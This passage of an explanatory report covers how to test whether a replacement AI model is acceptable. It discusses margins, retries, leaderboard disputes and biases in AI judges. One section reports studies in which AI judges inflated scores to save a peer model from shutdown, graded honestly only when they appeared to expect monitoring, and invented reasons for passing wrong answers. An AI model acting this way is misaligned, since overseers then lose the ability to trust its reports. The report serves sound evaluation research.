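- It commits hard violations, such as prohibited actions, no more often than the incumbent: H(new) ≤ H(old).
- It costs less to run per conversation: K(new) < K(old).

The tolerance δ is the margin. The conditions on quality and violations must hold separately in every operating context (each combination of procedures, tools and instructions the model works under), so a good result in one context cannot make up for a bad result in another. The insurer could likewise apply the conditions separately to each type of claim, and treat immediate payment on a lapsed policy as a hard violation.

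The definition doesn't set the size of the margin δ, and the verdict can depend on it. After five rounds of improvement, Meituan's model passed 94.1 per cent of simulated cases and GPT-5.4 passed 96.8 per cent. That 2.7-point loss is acceptable if the margin is 3 points but too large if it is 2, even before allowing for chance.

With real customers, satisfaction was 1.7 points higher for the new model than for GPT-5.4 over the same period. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.47), and Jiang and colleagues describe the two models as at parity. But failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, because a small survey could easily miss a real one. The p-value implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the new model could plausibly be as much as 2.2 points worse. It would therefore pass with a 3-point margin but, again, not with a 2-point one.

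### What a wider margin does

Suppose the insurer next wants to replace the model that sorts its commercial property claims, which are harder to sort. The incumbent's true accuracy is 80 per cent and the candidate's is 75 per cent, though the insurer doesn't know this. The insurer runs both models on the same 1,000 claims with a margin of 3 points. A good test should nearly always reject this candidate.

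Claims that both models get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the difference between their scores. What matters is the 15 per cent of claims that only one of them gets right: the incumbent alone on 10 per cent, and the candidate alone on 5 per cent. The standard error of the difference, roughly the typical gap between the result in a sample and the truth, is

√[(0.15 − 0.05²) ÷ 1,000] ≈ 0.0121, or 1.21 points.

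The one-sided 95 per cent bound lies 1.645 standard errors, or about 2.0 points, below the observed difference. The bound therefore stays above −3 only if the candidate scores no more than about 1.0 point below the incumbent. The candidate's true deficit is 5 points, so chance would have to improve the observed difference by at least about 3.3 standard errors, and the candidate would pass about once in 2,000 tests.

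Suppose a lenient evaluator counts 40 of the candidate's wrong answers as right, either to please the vendor or because the evaluator is an AI judge biased toward the candidate's style. The candidate then appears to be only 1 point behind and passes about half the time. Widening the margin to 7 points has the same effect even when the marking is accurate, because the candidate can then be up to 5.0 points behind and still pass.

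| Candidate | Claims | Margin | Marking | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 1,000 | 3 points | Accurate | 0.05% |
| 5 points worse | 1,000 | 3 points | 4 points too lenient | About 50% |
| 5 points worse | 1,000 | 7 points | Accurate | About 50% |
| As good as the incumbent | 1,000 | 3 points | Accurate | About 79% |
| As good as the incumbent | 2,000 | 3 points | Accurate | About 97% |

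These figures assume that the claims are a random sample of those the model will face, that the insurer knows the correct queue for each, and that the models differ on 15 per cent of claims in every row.

The fourth row shows why an honest manager might also want a wider margin. A candidate just as accurate as the incumbent fails about one test in five, and a team that sees a good model fail will be tempted to conclude that the rule is too strict. Testing on 2,000 claims solves this problem and still leaves the bad candidate almost no chance of passing. The larger test costs more because someone has to establish the correct queue for another 1,000 claims.

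A margin is easier to defend if it comes from a calculation. Suppose the insurer handles 50,000 of these claims a year and pays an average of $200 to correct each missorted one. Each percentage point of accuracy is then worth $100,000 a year. If the candidate saves $300,000 a year in running costs, the insurer breaks even at a loss of 3 points, and a loss of 7 points would leave it $400,000 a year worse off. The calculation leaves out the harm to customers whose claims are missorted, which is a reason to set the margin below 3 points. Anyone who later proposes 7 points would have to explain which of these figures had changed.

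### Dropped tests, changed weights and convenient baselines

Leaving out a single test can hide a serious failure, as one model in Meituan's experiments shows. Jiang and colleagues trained it by a standard method on a few hundred corrected mistakes, and it learned to hand each customer to a human in the first turn. It passed only 15.1 per cent of the simulated cases. But inspectors confirmed serious faults in only 1.88 per cent of its conversations, a lower rate than for the version Meituan deployed, because a conversation that ends at once gives the model few chances to make a mistake. If the team had relied on inspection alone, this model would have looked better than the deployed one. The insurer could make the same mistake by counting only wrongful payments, since a model that sent every claim to a human adjuster would make none.

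The absence of other tests is harder to notice. In *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, Kim (2026) replaced image-recognition models with slimmed-down versions that matched their accuracy. The rest of the system stayed the same, including a confidence threshold that sent roughly the least certain tenth of images to a human reviewer. In the tests of that threshold where accuracy was closest, 7 to 10 per cent of images switched between automatic acceptance and review. Images moved in both directions, so the reviewers' total workload could stay the same and hide the change. Kim also proves that two models can give the same answer to every input and still differ on any proportion of these decisions, because a model's answers don't show how confident it is.

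A changed decision isn't necessarily worse, so Kim treats whether service has deteriorated and whether the new model behaves like the old one as separate questions. The insurer needs a continuity test if its adjusters' rotas or fraud checks depend on the old model's confidence scores. If nothing depends on them, such a test mainly protects the incumbent, as the 98 per cent agreement rule did.

The weights given to different scores can also decide whether a candidate is accepted. Meituan promotes a new version if the average of two scores, accuracy in simulation and the share of conversations without a confirmed fault, is at least as high as the current version's. The fifth update lost 1.07 points on the first score and gained 2.14 on the second, so it passed. It would have failed if accuracy had counted for more than two-thirds of the total. Equal weights are a natural choice, but a team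 that chose the weights after seeing both scores could have justified either result.

An average also allows a gain to offset a loss, which the CARE definition of a replacement does not. Jiang and colleagues want this flexibility for routine updates, so that a small loss on one score does not block a larger gain on the other. Including wrongful payments in such an average would be dangerous for the insurer, because faster sorting of easy claims could then make up for paying fraudsters. The insurer would be safer setting a compulsory limit on wrongful payments and using weights only for the rest.

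The choice of baseline can make a candidate look better without changing its score. The insurer might run the incumbent without its latest instructions, or compare the candidate's results from a quiet summer with the incumbent's from the storm season. Meituan avoided comparing different periods by serving customers with both models at the same time. Cost comparisons also need a fair baseline. Meituan reports a saving of 70.5 per cent per order if the new model takes over completely, but this leaves out research, storage and the extra operations staff that an in-house model needs.

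A baseline that moves with each replacement lets quality slip gradually. If the insurer replaces its model five times and each candidate has to come within 3 points of the one before, accuracy could fall by almost 15 points without any candidate failing the test. To prevent this, the insurer can also set a minimum score that stays the same across replacements.

Test writers may have their own reasons to favour one model. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a blog post on private evaluators, points out that some firms sell training data to AI companies and also rank those companies' models. Such a firm has an incentive to choose questions that suit its clients, and its experts may come to prefer the style of answer they helped to teach. The insurer should therefore ask who wrote any ready-made test it adopts and what else they sell.

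### Repeated attempts

A candidate exactly at the margin passes 5 per cent of single attempts. If the vendor may make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. Attempts are independent only if each uses a fresh sample of claims, or if the versions submitted have unrelated errors. Resubmitting the same model on the same claims would reproduce the same score, so the chance would stay at 5 per cent. With ten similar versions tested on the same claims, it would be between 5 and 40 per cent.

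Retries help borderline candidates far more than bad ones. The candidate that is 5 points worse would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of passing in ten attempts, and would need well over a thousand attempts to reach an even chance. A 7-point margin would give it an even chance on its first attempt. An insurer that limits attempts but leaves the margin open to negotiation has therefore dealt with the smaller risk.

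Repeated attempts also inflate the winning score. If several equally good versions take the test, the best score will on average exceed their true level by some multiple of the standard error. A common formula for that multiple, √(2 ln N), is accurate only when N, the number of versions, is very large. For ten versions it gives 2.15, while the exact figure is 1.54. With a standard error of 1.21 points, the best of ten would look about 1.9 points better than it is, rather than the 2.6 points the formula gives.

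The insurer can correct for this in two simple ways. The first is to test the winner again on new claims, where its earlier luck gives it no advantage. A candidate at the margin would then have a 40 per cent chance of passing the first stage and a 5 per cent chance of passing the second, or 2 per cent overall. The second is to divide the permitted error among the attempts. If the insurer allows ten attempts and wants the total risk to stay at 5 per cent, each must meet a 0.5 per cent standard, and the candidate would have to score about 0.1 point above the incumbent instead of 1.0 point below. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) combines both ideas for AI systems that repeatedly propose their own successors. It sets an error budget for the whole series and uses fresh tests in which both models face the same tasks.

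Meituan deployed the best of four versions that the team had trained and scored on the same 559 simulated cases. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that differences of a few faults between the versions mean little. The second stage, a comparison with live customers, was useful because it used new evidence, although few customers gave ratings.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute over repeated attempts concerns Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their question, and the operator converts the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed records of about 2 million of these comparisons and sampled the site from January to March 2025. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4 and another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models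 that interpret images, and that Google had tested ten. Companies did not have to release the variants or publish their scores.

To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

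LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the uncertainty ranges for the identical copies' scores overlap, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can enter several copies and keep the highest score benefits from that noise. The experiment shows that the advantage exists, but one pair of copies can't show how large it usually is.

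The two sides disagree much more about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent simulation results. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while their main text gives about 50 points from twenty. In LMArena's own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. Most of this gap arises because the two sides assume different spreads in the variants' scores. By the exact multiples for the best of N, a 50-point gain from twenty variants implies that their scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and an 11-point gain from fifty implies about 5.

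*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the operator's position, explains why the assumptions differ. It argues that the researchers mix real differences between models with luck in the voting, and that only the luck is a bias, which fades as new votes arrive. It also considers helping a company find its best model part of a benchmark's job. The distinction between real differences and luck is a good one, and it applies to the insurer too, which has no reason to complain if a vendor tries ten versions and sends the one that really sorts claims best.

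But the version that wins the most votes may not be the best for other purposes. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena acknowledged that Meta's high-ranking entry, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and added the version that the public could download. Willison also objected that LMArena's reply to the study missed its most interesting point, that the public never learns how many of a company's attempts were mediocre if the company can test dozens of models and publish only the winner.

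Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter as many variants as its systems could handle. LMSYS (2024), the group then behind the site, did publish a policy that allows companies to test unreleased models anonymously. In its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that everyone could test several variants, which suggests that smaller developers could easily have missed this before. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories.

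Both sides had something to gain. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. LMArena's business depends on the leaderboard's reputation.

### What has changed on the leaderboard

By September 2025 the rules of LMArena (2025) explicitly permitted multiple variants. They also required the operator to mark a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes had arrived. This deals with the luck in the winning score, at least for readers who notice the label. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April 2026 policy under the company's new name, covers models that Arena ranks shortly before their public release. Developers must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model, and Arena removes any that turn out to differ, which closes the gap that Meta's customised entry had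 exposed.

The central complaint still applies to Arena's latest policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which lets developers test multiple private variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its rating settles. Once testing of a public model begins, nobody can stop it. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on variants, for example three at a time, but the policy includes neither measure.

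The operator has become a business whose customers include the companies it ranks. In January 2026, LMArena (2026) announced that it sold evaluations to AI companies, that it worked with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and that its annualised sales had passed $30 million. They reached $100 million in June, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*. These sales don't show that Arena has favoured a customer, but they give it more to lose from a strict limit on private testing, much like the evaluator that sells extra submissions in Dave and colleagues' simulation.

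### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A party with a stake in the result can also pay for the test. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI's o3 model scored 25.3 per cent on it when no other model had passed 2 per cent. According to ZDNet Korea's *AI 평가의 역설...기술 발전 아닌 '관심 끌기' 경쟁으로 변질됐다*, it later emerged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark without public disclosure, had commissioned 300 of the problems, and had access to the problems and answers except for a holdout set.

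In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, responded that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the material, and that the holdout set would let Epoch check results independently.

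ZDNet Korea calls the arrangement plain cheating, which goes further than the facts it reports. Access to the answers does not prove that OpenAI used them, and a much better model would also have scored much higher. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was true. A verbal promise leaves no document to check, and a holdout set protects the result only if the evaluator runs the model on it and publishes that score separately. If the insurer's vendor offers to pay for or supply the 1,000 test claims, the insurer should accept only with a written ban on training on them and a second set of claims that the vendor has never seen.

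### Writing the rule and keeping a dated copy

The insurer should complete the acceptance rule before it receives the candidate, and certainly before anyone runs a pilot. The rule needs to cover:

- the intended use, and the exact version and settings of both models
- how many claims the insurer will draw, from what period, and who settles disputes about the correct queue
- every test, with its weight or with a note that the candidate must pass it
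- the margin, the calculation behind it and the level of confidence required
- how many attempts the vendor gets, and what counts as an attempt
- who may change the rule or grant an exception

Someone with no stake in the verdict, such as the insurer's external auditor, should hold a dated copy of the plan. Otherwise, a manager who controls the only file can edit it and later claim that the margin was always 7 points. Depositing a copy takes almost no effort and lets any reader compare the tests in the plan with those in the report.

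The vendor can see the rule without seeing the claims. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, shows in a theoretical model that a fixed, published set of tasks encourages developers to train narrowly for it, while a random private selection encourages broader improvement until repeated rounds reveal the selection.

Registration does not correct a bad rule. If the vendor talked the insurer into a 7-point margin at the start, the rule will already be captured when the auditor receives it. Someone who did not negotiate with the vendor should therefore review the margin and the list of tests before the insurer deposits them.

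### Changing the rule for a good reason

Even a careful rule may need correction. Halfway through the test, the insurer's staff might discover that 60 of the 1,000 claims came from a product it no longer sells. Removing them would be reasonable, but it would also help a candidate that handles those claims badly. The record of each change should include the date, the reason, who proposed it and which results that person had already seen. The evaluator can then report the verdict under both the old rule and the new one. The change hardly matters if the candidate passes under both, but the audit committee should examine it if the candidate passes only under the new rule.

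Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* is an example of such a record. On 30 September 2026 Arena changed its score for how well AI agents respond to correction. The old score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. The new score counts every turn that Arena can judge. On 12 October Arena changed its command-line error score for a similar reason, and many models moved in the ranking.

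Both explanations are convincing, but they don't show whether the results prompted the change. Arena also wrote that the newest frontier models had an advantage that the old correction score did not account for, and companies that make such models buy its evaluations. Readers can at least see when the change happened and who gained, and Arena has promised to publish past scores recalculated by the new methods. A buyer that has to give one verdict on one candidate needs a stricter standard than a continuously updated leaderboard, because the buyer cannot correct a bad verdict with next month's votes.

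### Recording every attempt

The evaluator, rather than the vendor, should keep the log of attempts and make each entry before the run starts. Otherwise, an attempt that is going badly can be relabeled a "technical trial" and left out of the count. The entry needs the model version, the start time and the set of claims. Later, the evaluator adds the score or the reason the run stopped. The insurer can compare the log with the vendor's server records and the bills for computing time to find runs that the log omits.

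Vendors have good reasons to test unfinished models, and a strict limit makes that harder. A separate practice set solves most of this problem. The vendor can run as many versions as it likes on 500 practice claims, then enter one version in the official test of 1,000 claims. The insurer has to label the extra claims, but it gets a better candidate and a result that needs no correction for retries. If a technical fault interrupts the official run, the evaluator can allow another and record why.

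### Masking the models

Staff who know which answers came from the candidate may mark them more generously and agree more readily to leave out an awkward claim. To prevent this, someone who does no marking can randomly label the models A and B and withhold the key until the evaluator has settled every disputed claim and exclusion. Meituan's inspection process hides the model's identity from reviewers for the same reason.

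Masking works well when the answer is just one of three queues, but less well when the models also write out their reasons, because a marker may recognise a familiar style. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that voters on Chatbot Arena can identify some models by asking their names. The insurer can remove names and standard phrases, then ask the markers afterwards which model they thought was which. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the masking has failed and the lenient marking it was meant to prevent remains possible.

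Costs and response times can also identify a model, so different people should assess them. Masking doesn't correct a margin that was too wide from the start, so the insurer needs both masking and a fixed rule.

### Granting exceptions

Sometimes an organisation has good reason to use a candidate that failed. The supplier may be about to withdraw the incumbent, and a model that is 4 points worse may be better than no model. The organisation is then under pressure to loosen the rule until the candidate passes, which leaves a false record and gives the next vendor a wider margin to cite.

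It is better to leave the failure on record and let someone else decide whether to proceed. That should be neither the evaluator, who would face pressure to find a reason to approve the model, nor the manager who promised the savings. At the insurer, it could be the chair of the audit committee. A written exception would state the size of the shortfall, the reason for accepting it, any extra safeguards, such as human review of all storm claims, and an expiry date. The evaluator's report would still read "failed", and claims handlers would know that the model they were using had not met the standard.

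## Choosing AI judges that do not favour or resemble the candidate

To apply its acceptance rule, the insurer can use a short program to check whether each of the 1,000 claims went to the right one of the three queues, because it already knows where each belongs. But suppose the claims model also explains each decision in a few sentences that adjusters rely on and customers may read. These explanations have no answer key, and people would need weeks to mark 2,000 of them from two models. An AI judge can mark them in an afternoon, which is why the laboratory's specimen statement lists one.

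### How an AI judge works

Most AI judges are ordinary language models with special instructions. The evaluator sends the judge a claim, an explanation and a rubric that describes what a good explanation contains. The judge scores the explanation, or picks the better of two, and a program extracts the verdicts and adds them up. The judge has no answer key. It produces a verdict the same way it would write an explanation, so the habits and gaps it acquired in training affect its verdicts.

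Small details of the judge's instructions matter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge required to give its score first will then write reasons to justify it, and tests asking for the reasons first. The paper also shows that judges can give tidy work too much credit. One judge gave a piece of software 4 out of 5, while a human expert gave it 2. In another case, an AI agent correctly identified a three-year lock-in as the main problem with a contract, but the judge failed it for not mentioning a punctuation error.

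Errors like these can affect any candidate, but two other faults depend on how the judge is related to the candidate. The judge may give high marks to text that resembles its own, or it may overlook an error because it would have made the same one. These faults need different remedies, because removing a model's name may reduce favouritism but won't help a judge that makes the same mistake about flood cover as the candidate.

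### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own answers above equally good answers from other models. It is hard to measure because researchers must first establish that the answers are equally good. A strong model that beats a weak one on every question should prefer its own answers every time, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early studies could count such correct verdicts as bias. Models that are good at a task also tend to be good at judging it, so the most accurate judges could look the most biased.

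To separate bias from quality, researchers need a second measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a judge gives its own answers with a "gold" judgement, a trusted verdict that stands in for their true quality. Suppose a judge gives its own answers 8.5 on average and a rival's answers 7. If the gold score for the judge's answers is 8.3, its bias towards them is only 0.2, even though it scored them 1.5 higher than the rival's. The method depends on the accuracy of the gold judgements, and if another AI model supplied them, that model's biases would affect the result.

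*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examines judges that check answers against specific criteria, which might be expected to leave less room for taste. It also tests whether judges favour their own outputs merely because the text is familiar, meaning that they find its next words easy to predict. Familiarity does not fully explain the bias, at least for programming. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the paper's measure of self-preference was still 1.48 on a programming benchmark, where 1 would mean no bias, but only 1.03 on a health benchmark. The programming figure rose to 1.88 for outputs that the judge correctly identified as its own.

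The objection about quality is a good reason to distrust large raw figures, but the bias still exists. Its size varies so much between tasks that the insurer cannot apply a published study's correction to claims explanations.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model from a different company. Developers often train one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, has written. The student picks up some of the teacher's style, and its marks may rise when the teacher or a close relative acts as judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, named this problem and tested it in four steps:

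- They gave 30,000 prompts to three teachers: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3.
- They trained a separate copy of a small Mistral model on each teacher's answers, then did the same with a Qwen model.
- They had the students answer two standard sets of questions, 500 in one and 805 in the other.
- They asked the teachers to pick the better answer from each pair of students.

The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. If each student won 60 per cent of comparisons under its own teacher and 40 per cent under the other student's teacher, the score would be 20 per cent. The table gives the average over both sets of questions.

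| The two teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A difference in quality cannot easily explain the four large scores, because both judges compared the same answers and a better student should have won under either. The judges might have different but defensible standards, such as thoroughness and brevity, which they passed on to their students. Even then, a vendor that had trained its candidate on GPT-4o's answers would gain by persuading the insurer to use GPT-4o as the judge.

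The two scores near zero could mean that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were impartial, or that their preferences were so similar that each favoured the other's students as much as its own. The score measures only the disagreement between two judges, so it would be near zero in either case.

The bias grew with the share of training data that came from the related teacher, and it was strongest in the smallest students. It mainly affected subjective questions, which would include whether an explanation is clear. These models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to the size of the bias today. How the bias arises still matters to the insurer, because a cheap claims model may well be a small student of a large one. The insurer should therefore ask the vendor who built the candidate and which models wrote its training data.

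### Telling the judge what depends on its score

A judge may also score a model more leniently if it knows what will happen to that model. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues tested eight leading models that had to assess or manage another AI agent, their "peer", when doing the job properly would lead to the peer's shutdown.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, describes the two tasks that involved scoring. In one, the model scored 20 of the peer's outputs against a benchmark, and the peer would be withdrawn if its score fell below a threshold. The researchers had made the outputs bad enough to fail. In the other, the model graded a set of financial results from A to C. The figures showed steady losses, so the guidelines required a C, which would also trigger the shutdown.

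A file, the model's instructions or a memory summary described its past work with the peer and included a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Nobody asked the model to protect the peer. The reported rates of score inflation are differences from a baseline, which should remove ordinary marking errors.

All eight models in the study protected the peer in at least one of the ways measured, and did so more when they had a friendly history with it. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that some models inflated scores to keep a peer above the threshold, and that some graded accurately only when they appeared to expect human monitoring. Gemini 3 Pro produced elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task, which an evaluator would notice more easily than an inflated score. The rates of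 up to 99 per cent in news coverage come from tasks other than scoring, so they do not show how often judges inflate marks.

The replication confirmed the direction of most results in five models, but not their size. Its figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, their results changed too. Both studies used a small AI model to extract the scores and identify refusals.

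One of the replication's controls replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the rates for humans and AI peers did not differ significantly. A small difference could have gone undetected, but the result is evidence against the idea that the models were loyal to other AI systems in particular.

Critics object that the scenarios were staged, and that the models may have recognised them as tests. According to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai expected the result because the models learn from human writing and people tend to protect one another. Another researcher, Peter Wallich, thought the study made the models seem too human. The study lists role-play as a possible explanation, and Potter replied to critics that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and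 does not imply a motive.

Google DeepMind had found that similar behaviour in earlier experiments almost vanished when the instructions did not stress the importance of the model's goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer study, told Kahn that that study's instructions contained no such language. Models also differ in how they respond to shutdown decisions. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang sorted four models' responses into three profiles, one of which was full compliance.

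The objections make it hard to predict how often this would happen in ordinary service. They matter less to an evaluator, because an inflated score is wrong even if the model was only playing a loyal colleague. But the scenarios included a shared history and a threat of shutdown, and the insurer has no reason to give its judge either.

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports a simpler experiment without the shared history. Three judges labelled the same 1,520 responses safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions. One set was neutral. Each of the others warned of a different consequence: low scores would lead to the model being retrained, low scores would lead to it being permanently withdrawn, or high scores would lead to it being deployed to millions of users.

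The largest effect Gupta and colleagues highlight came from a version of DeepSeek-R1. It labelled 33.1 per cent of one group of subtly harmful responses unsafe under neutral instructions, but only 23.3 per cent when the instructions said that high scores would lead to wider deployment. They report much smaller average reductions, of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across two safety benchmarks, but their own detailed results average between 0.3 and 2.6 points. In some individual results, the share labelled unsafe rose. All three judges were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

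Even a small shift matters when the insurer's margin is 3 points, and reading the judge's reasoning might not reveal it. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in 4,560 judgements found no mention of the consequences. The insurer can avoid the problem by not telling the judge about the contract, the savings or what happens to the losing model.

### Errors that judges share

An impartial judge can still be wrong about the same things as the candidate. If both learned from web pages that confuse flood damage with storm damage, the judge will approve the candidate's mistaken explanation. Adding judges helps only if the new ones make different mistakes.

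Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often AI judges make the same errors. Nine models from seven families (related models from one developer) read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. If the models had made their errors independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. It was right 72 per cent of the time, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1 per cent of the pairs; independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent.

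Kohli estimates that the nine votes carried as much information as 2.18 independent ones. The figure hardly changed when the instructions were reworded, and it was 1.99 on a separate test where judges chose the better of two answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Following the advice to request reasons before a score may therefore improve one judge's marking, but it won't make a panel more independent.

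Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings. Ambiguity cannot fully explain the correlation between their errors, because it also appeared on pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. All of Kohli's tests used fixed labels or choices, and judges of longer explanations may share more or fewer errors.

Two other studies also found far fewer independent votes than judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), which is about labelling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and instructions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used ten open-weight judges. The studies differ on how much it helps to choose judges from different families.

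| Study | Judges | Equivalent independent judges | Extra error correlation within a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 2.2 | 0.05 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 2.6 | 0.19 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 3.5 | 0.19 on one dataset |

A correlation of 0 means two judges' errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always err together. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs consisted of judges from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, and the panel beat every individual judge. Choosing a judge from another family is therefore sensible, but the insurer can't assume that this judge will be independent.

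Some errors seem common to all model families. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on whether AI agents had finished tasks on a computer. In every family, the judges erred mainly by accepting unfinished tasks as complete, because they relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. A claims judge might likewise accept "I checked that the policy was active" without evidence that the candidate had checked.

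### The common-cause model

Engineers have long faced the same problem with backup systems. A second pump doesn't protect a plant if the same flood stops both pumps. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the engineers' model of common-cause failure to AI auditors.

Suppose the first judge misses a proportion p₁ of faults and the second misses p₂, and their misses have correlation ρ. The proportion that both miss is

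p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two judges each miss 10 per cent of faults, the probability that both miss the same fault is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. This is 1 per cent if their misses are independent (ρ = 0) and 10 per cent if they coincide perfectly (ρ = 1), in which case the second judge adds nothing.

A second formula converts n equally correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

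n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Ghanem and Al-Bander round Kohli's result to say that nine judges are worth two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. If each judge misses 10 per cent of faults, two such judges would both miss 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.44, or about 5 per cent, five times as many as two independent judges. Kohli's directly measured average correlation of 0.39 gives 4.5 per cent, so the rounding makes little difference. At a correlation of 0.44, no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.3 independent ones.

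The first formula also applies to a candidate and its judge. Suppose the candidate gets 10 per cent of cases wrong, and the judge would fail to spot a fault in 10 per cent of cases. If their errors were independent, the judge would miss 10 per cent of the candidate's mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.44, it would miss about half, because the candidate's mistakes would be concentrated where the judge is weakest. However, Kohli measured correlations between judges, and nobody knows whether the same figure holds between a claims model and its judge.

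The common-cause model assumes that all judges miss some faults for a shared reason, and that each judge separately misses some of the rest. If each judge misses 10 per cent of faults and the correlation between judges' misses is 0.44, about 4.6 per cent of all faults are missed for the shared reason, and no panel of similar judges could catch them.

But the same correlation could arise even if there were no faults that all judges are bound to miss. Faults may vary in difficulty, so that judges tend to miss the same ones but a large panel still catches most of them. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit this objection to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations. The table gives the share of faults that every judge misses under each assumption.

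| Judges | Independent | Common cause | Varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| 9 | Almost none | 4.6% | 0.9% |

Data on pairs of judges can't show which of the two correlated models is right, because the models differ only from the third judge onward. The 4.6 per cent is therefore the highest floor that fits the data. The table also assumes that a single judge's objection flags an explanation. Requiring a majority would let more faults through but raise fewer false alarms.

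### A three-part grade for independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander also propose a way to grade an audit's independence. The audit gets a separate score from 0 to 3 for who controls the auditor, what technical components the auditor shares with the system under audit, and how well the evidence resists tampering. The lowest score is the overall grade.

| Score | Control | Components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
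| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Another version of the model, with shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | Another family, vendor and set of tools | Records that reveal later changes |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with guaranteed access | No shared AI component, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records that also prove where they came from |

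The laboratory in the specimen statement could score 3 for control, since the insurer hires it and the contract can guarantee access. Its judge could score 2 for components if the candidate really belongs to another family and the two share no tools. But if the verdict relied on logs that the vendor could rewrite, the evidence score and the overall grade would be 1. If the vendor refuses to disclose the candidate's origins, the components score can be at most 1, even if the judge is unrelated.

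Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the scheme by calculating how often different audits would catch and report a fault that the audited system had missed. An in-house team using ordinary logs and a model from the same family as the audited system would report 5.9 per cent of two kinds of fault and none of two others. An outside firm using a different model, fixed checks and well-protected records would report at least 77.3 per cent of each kind.

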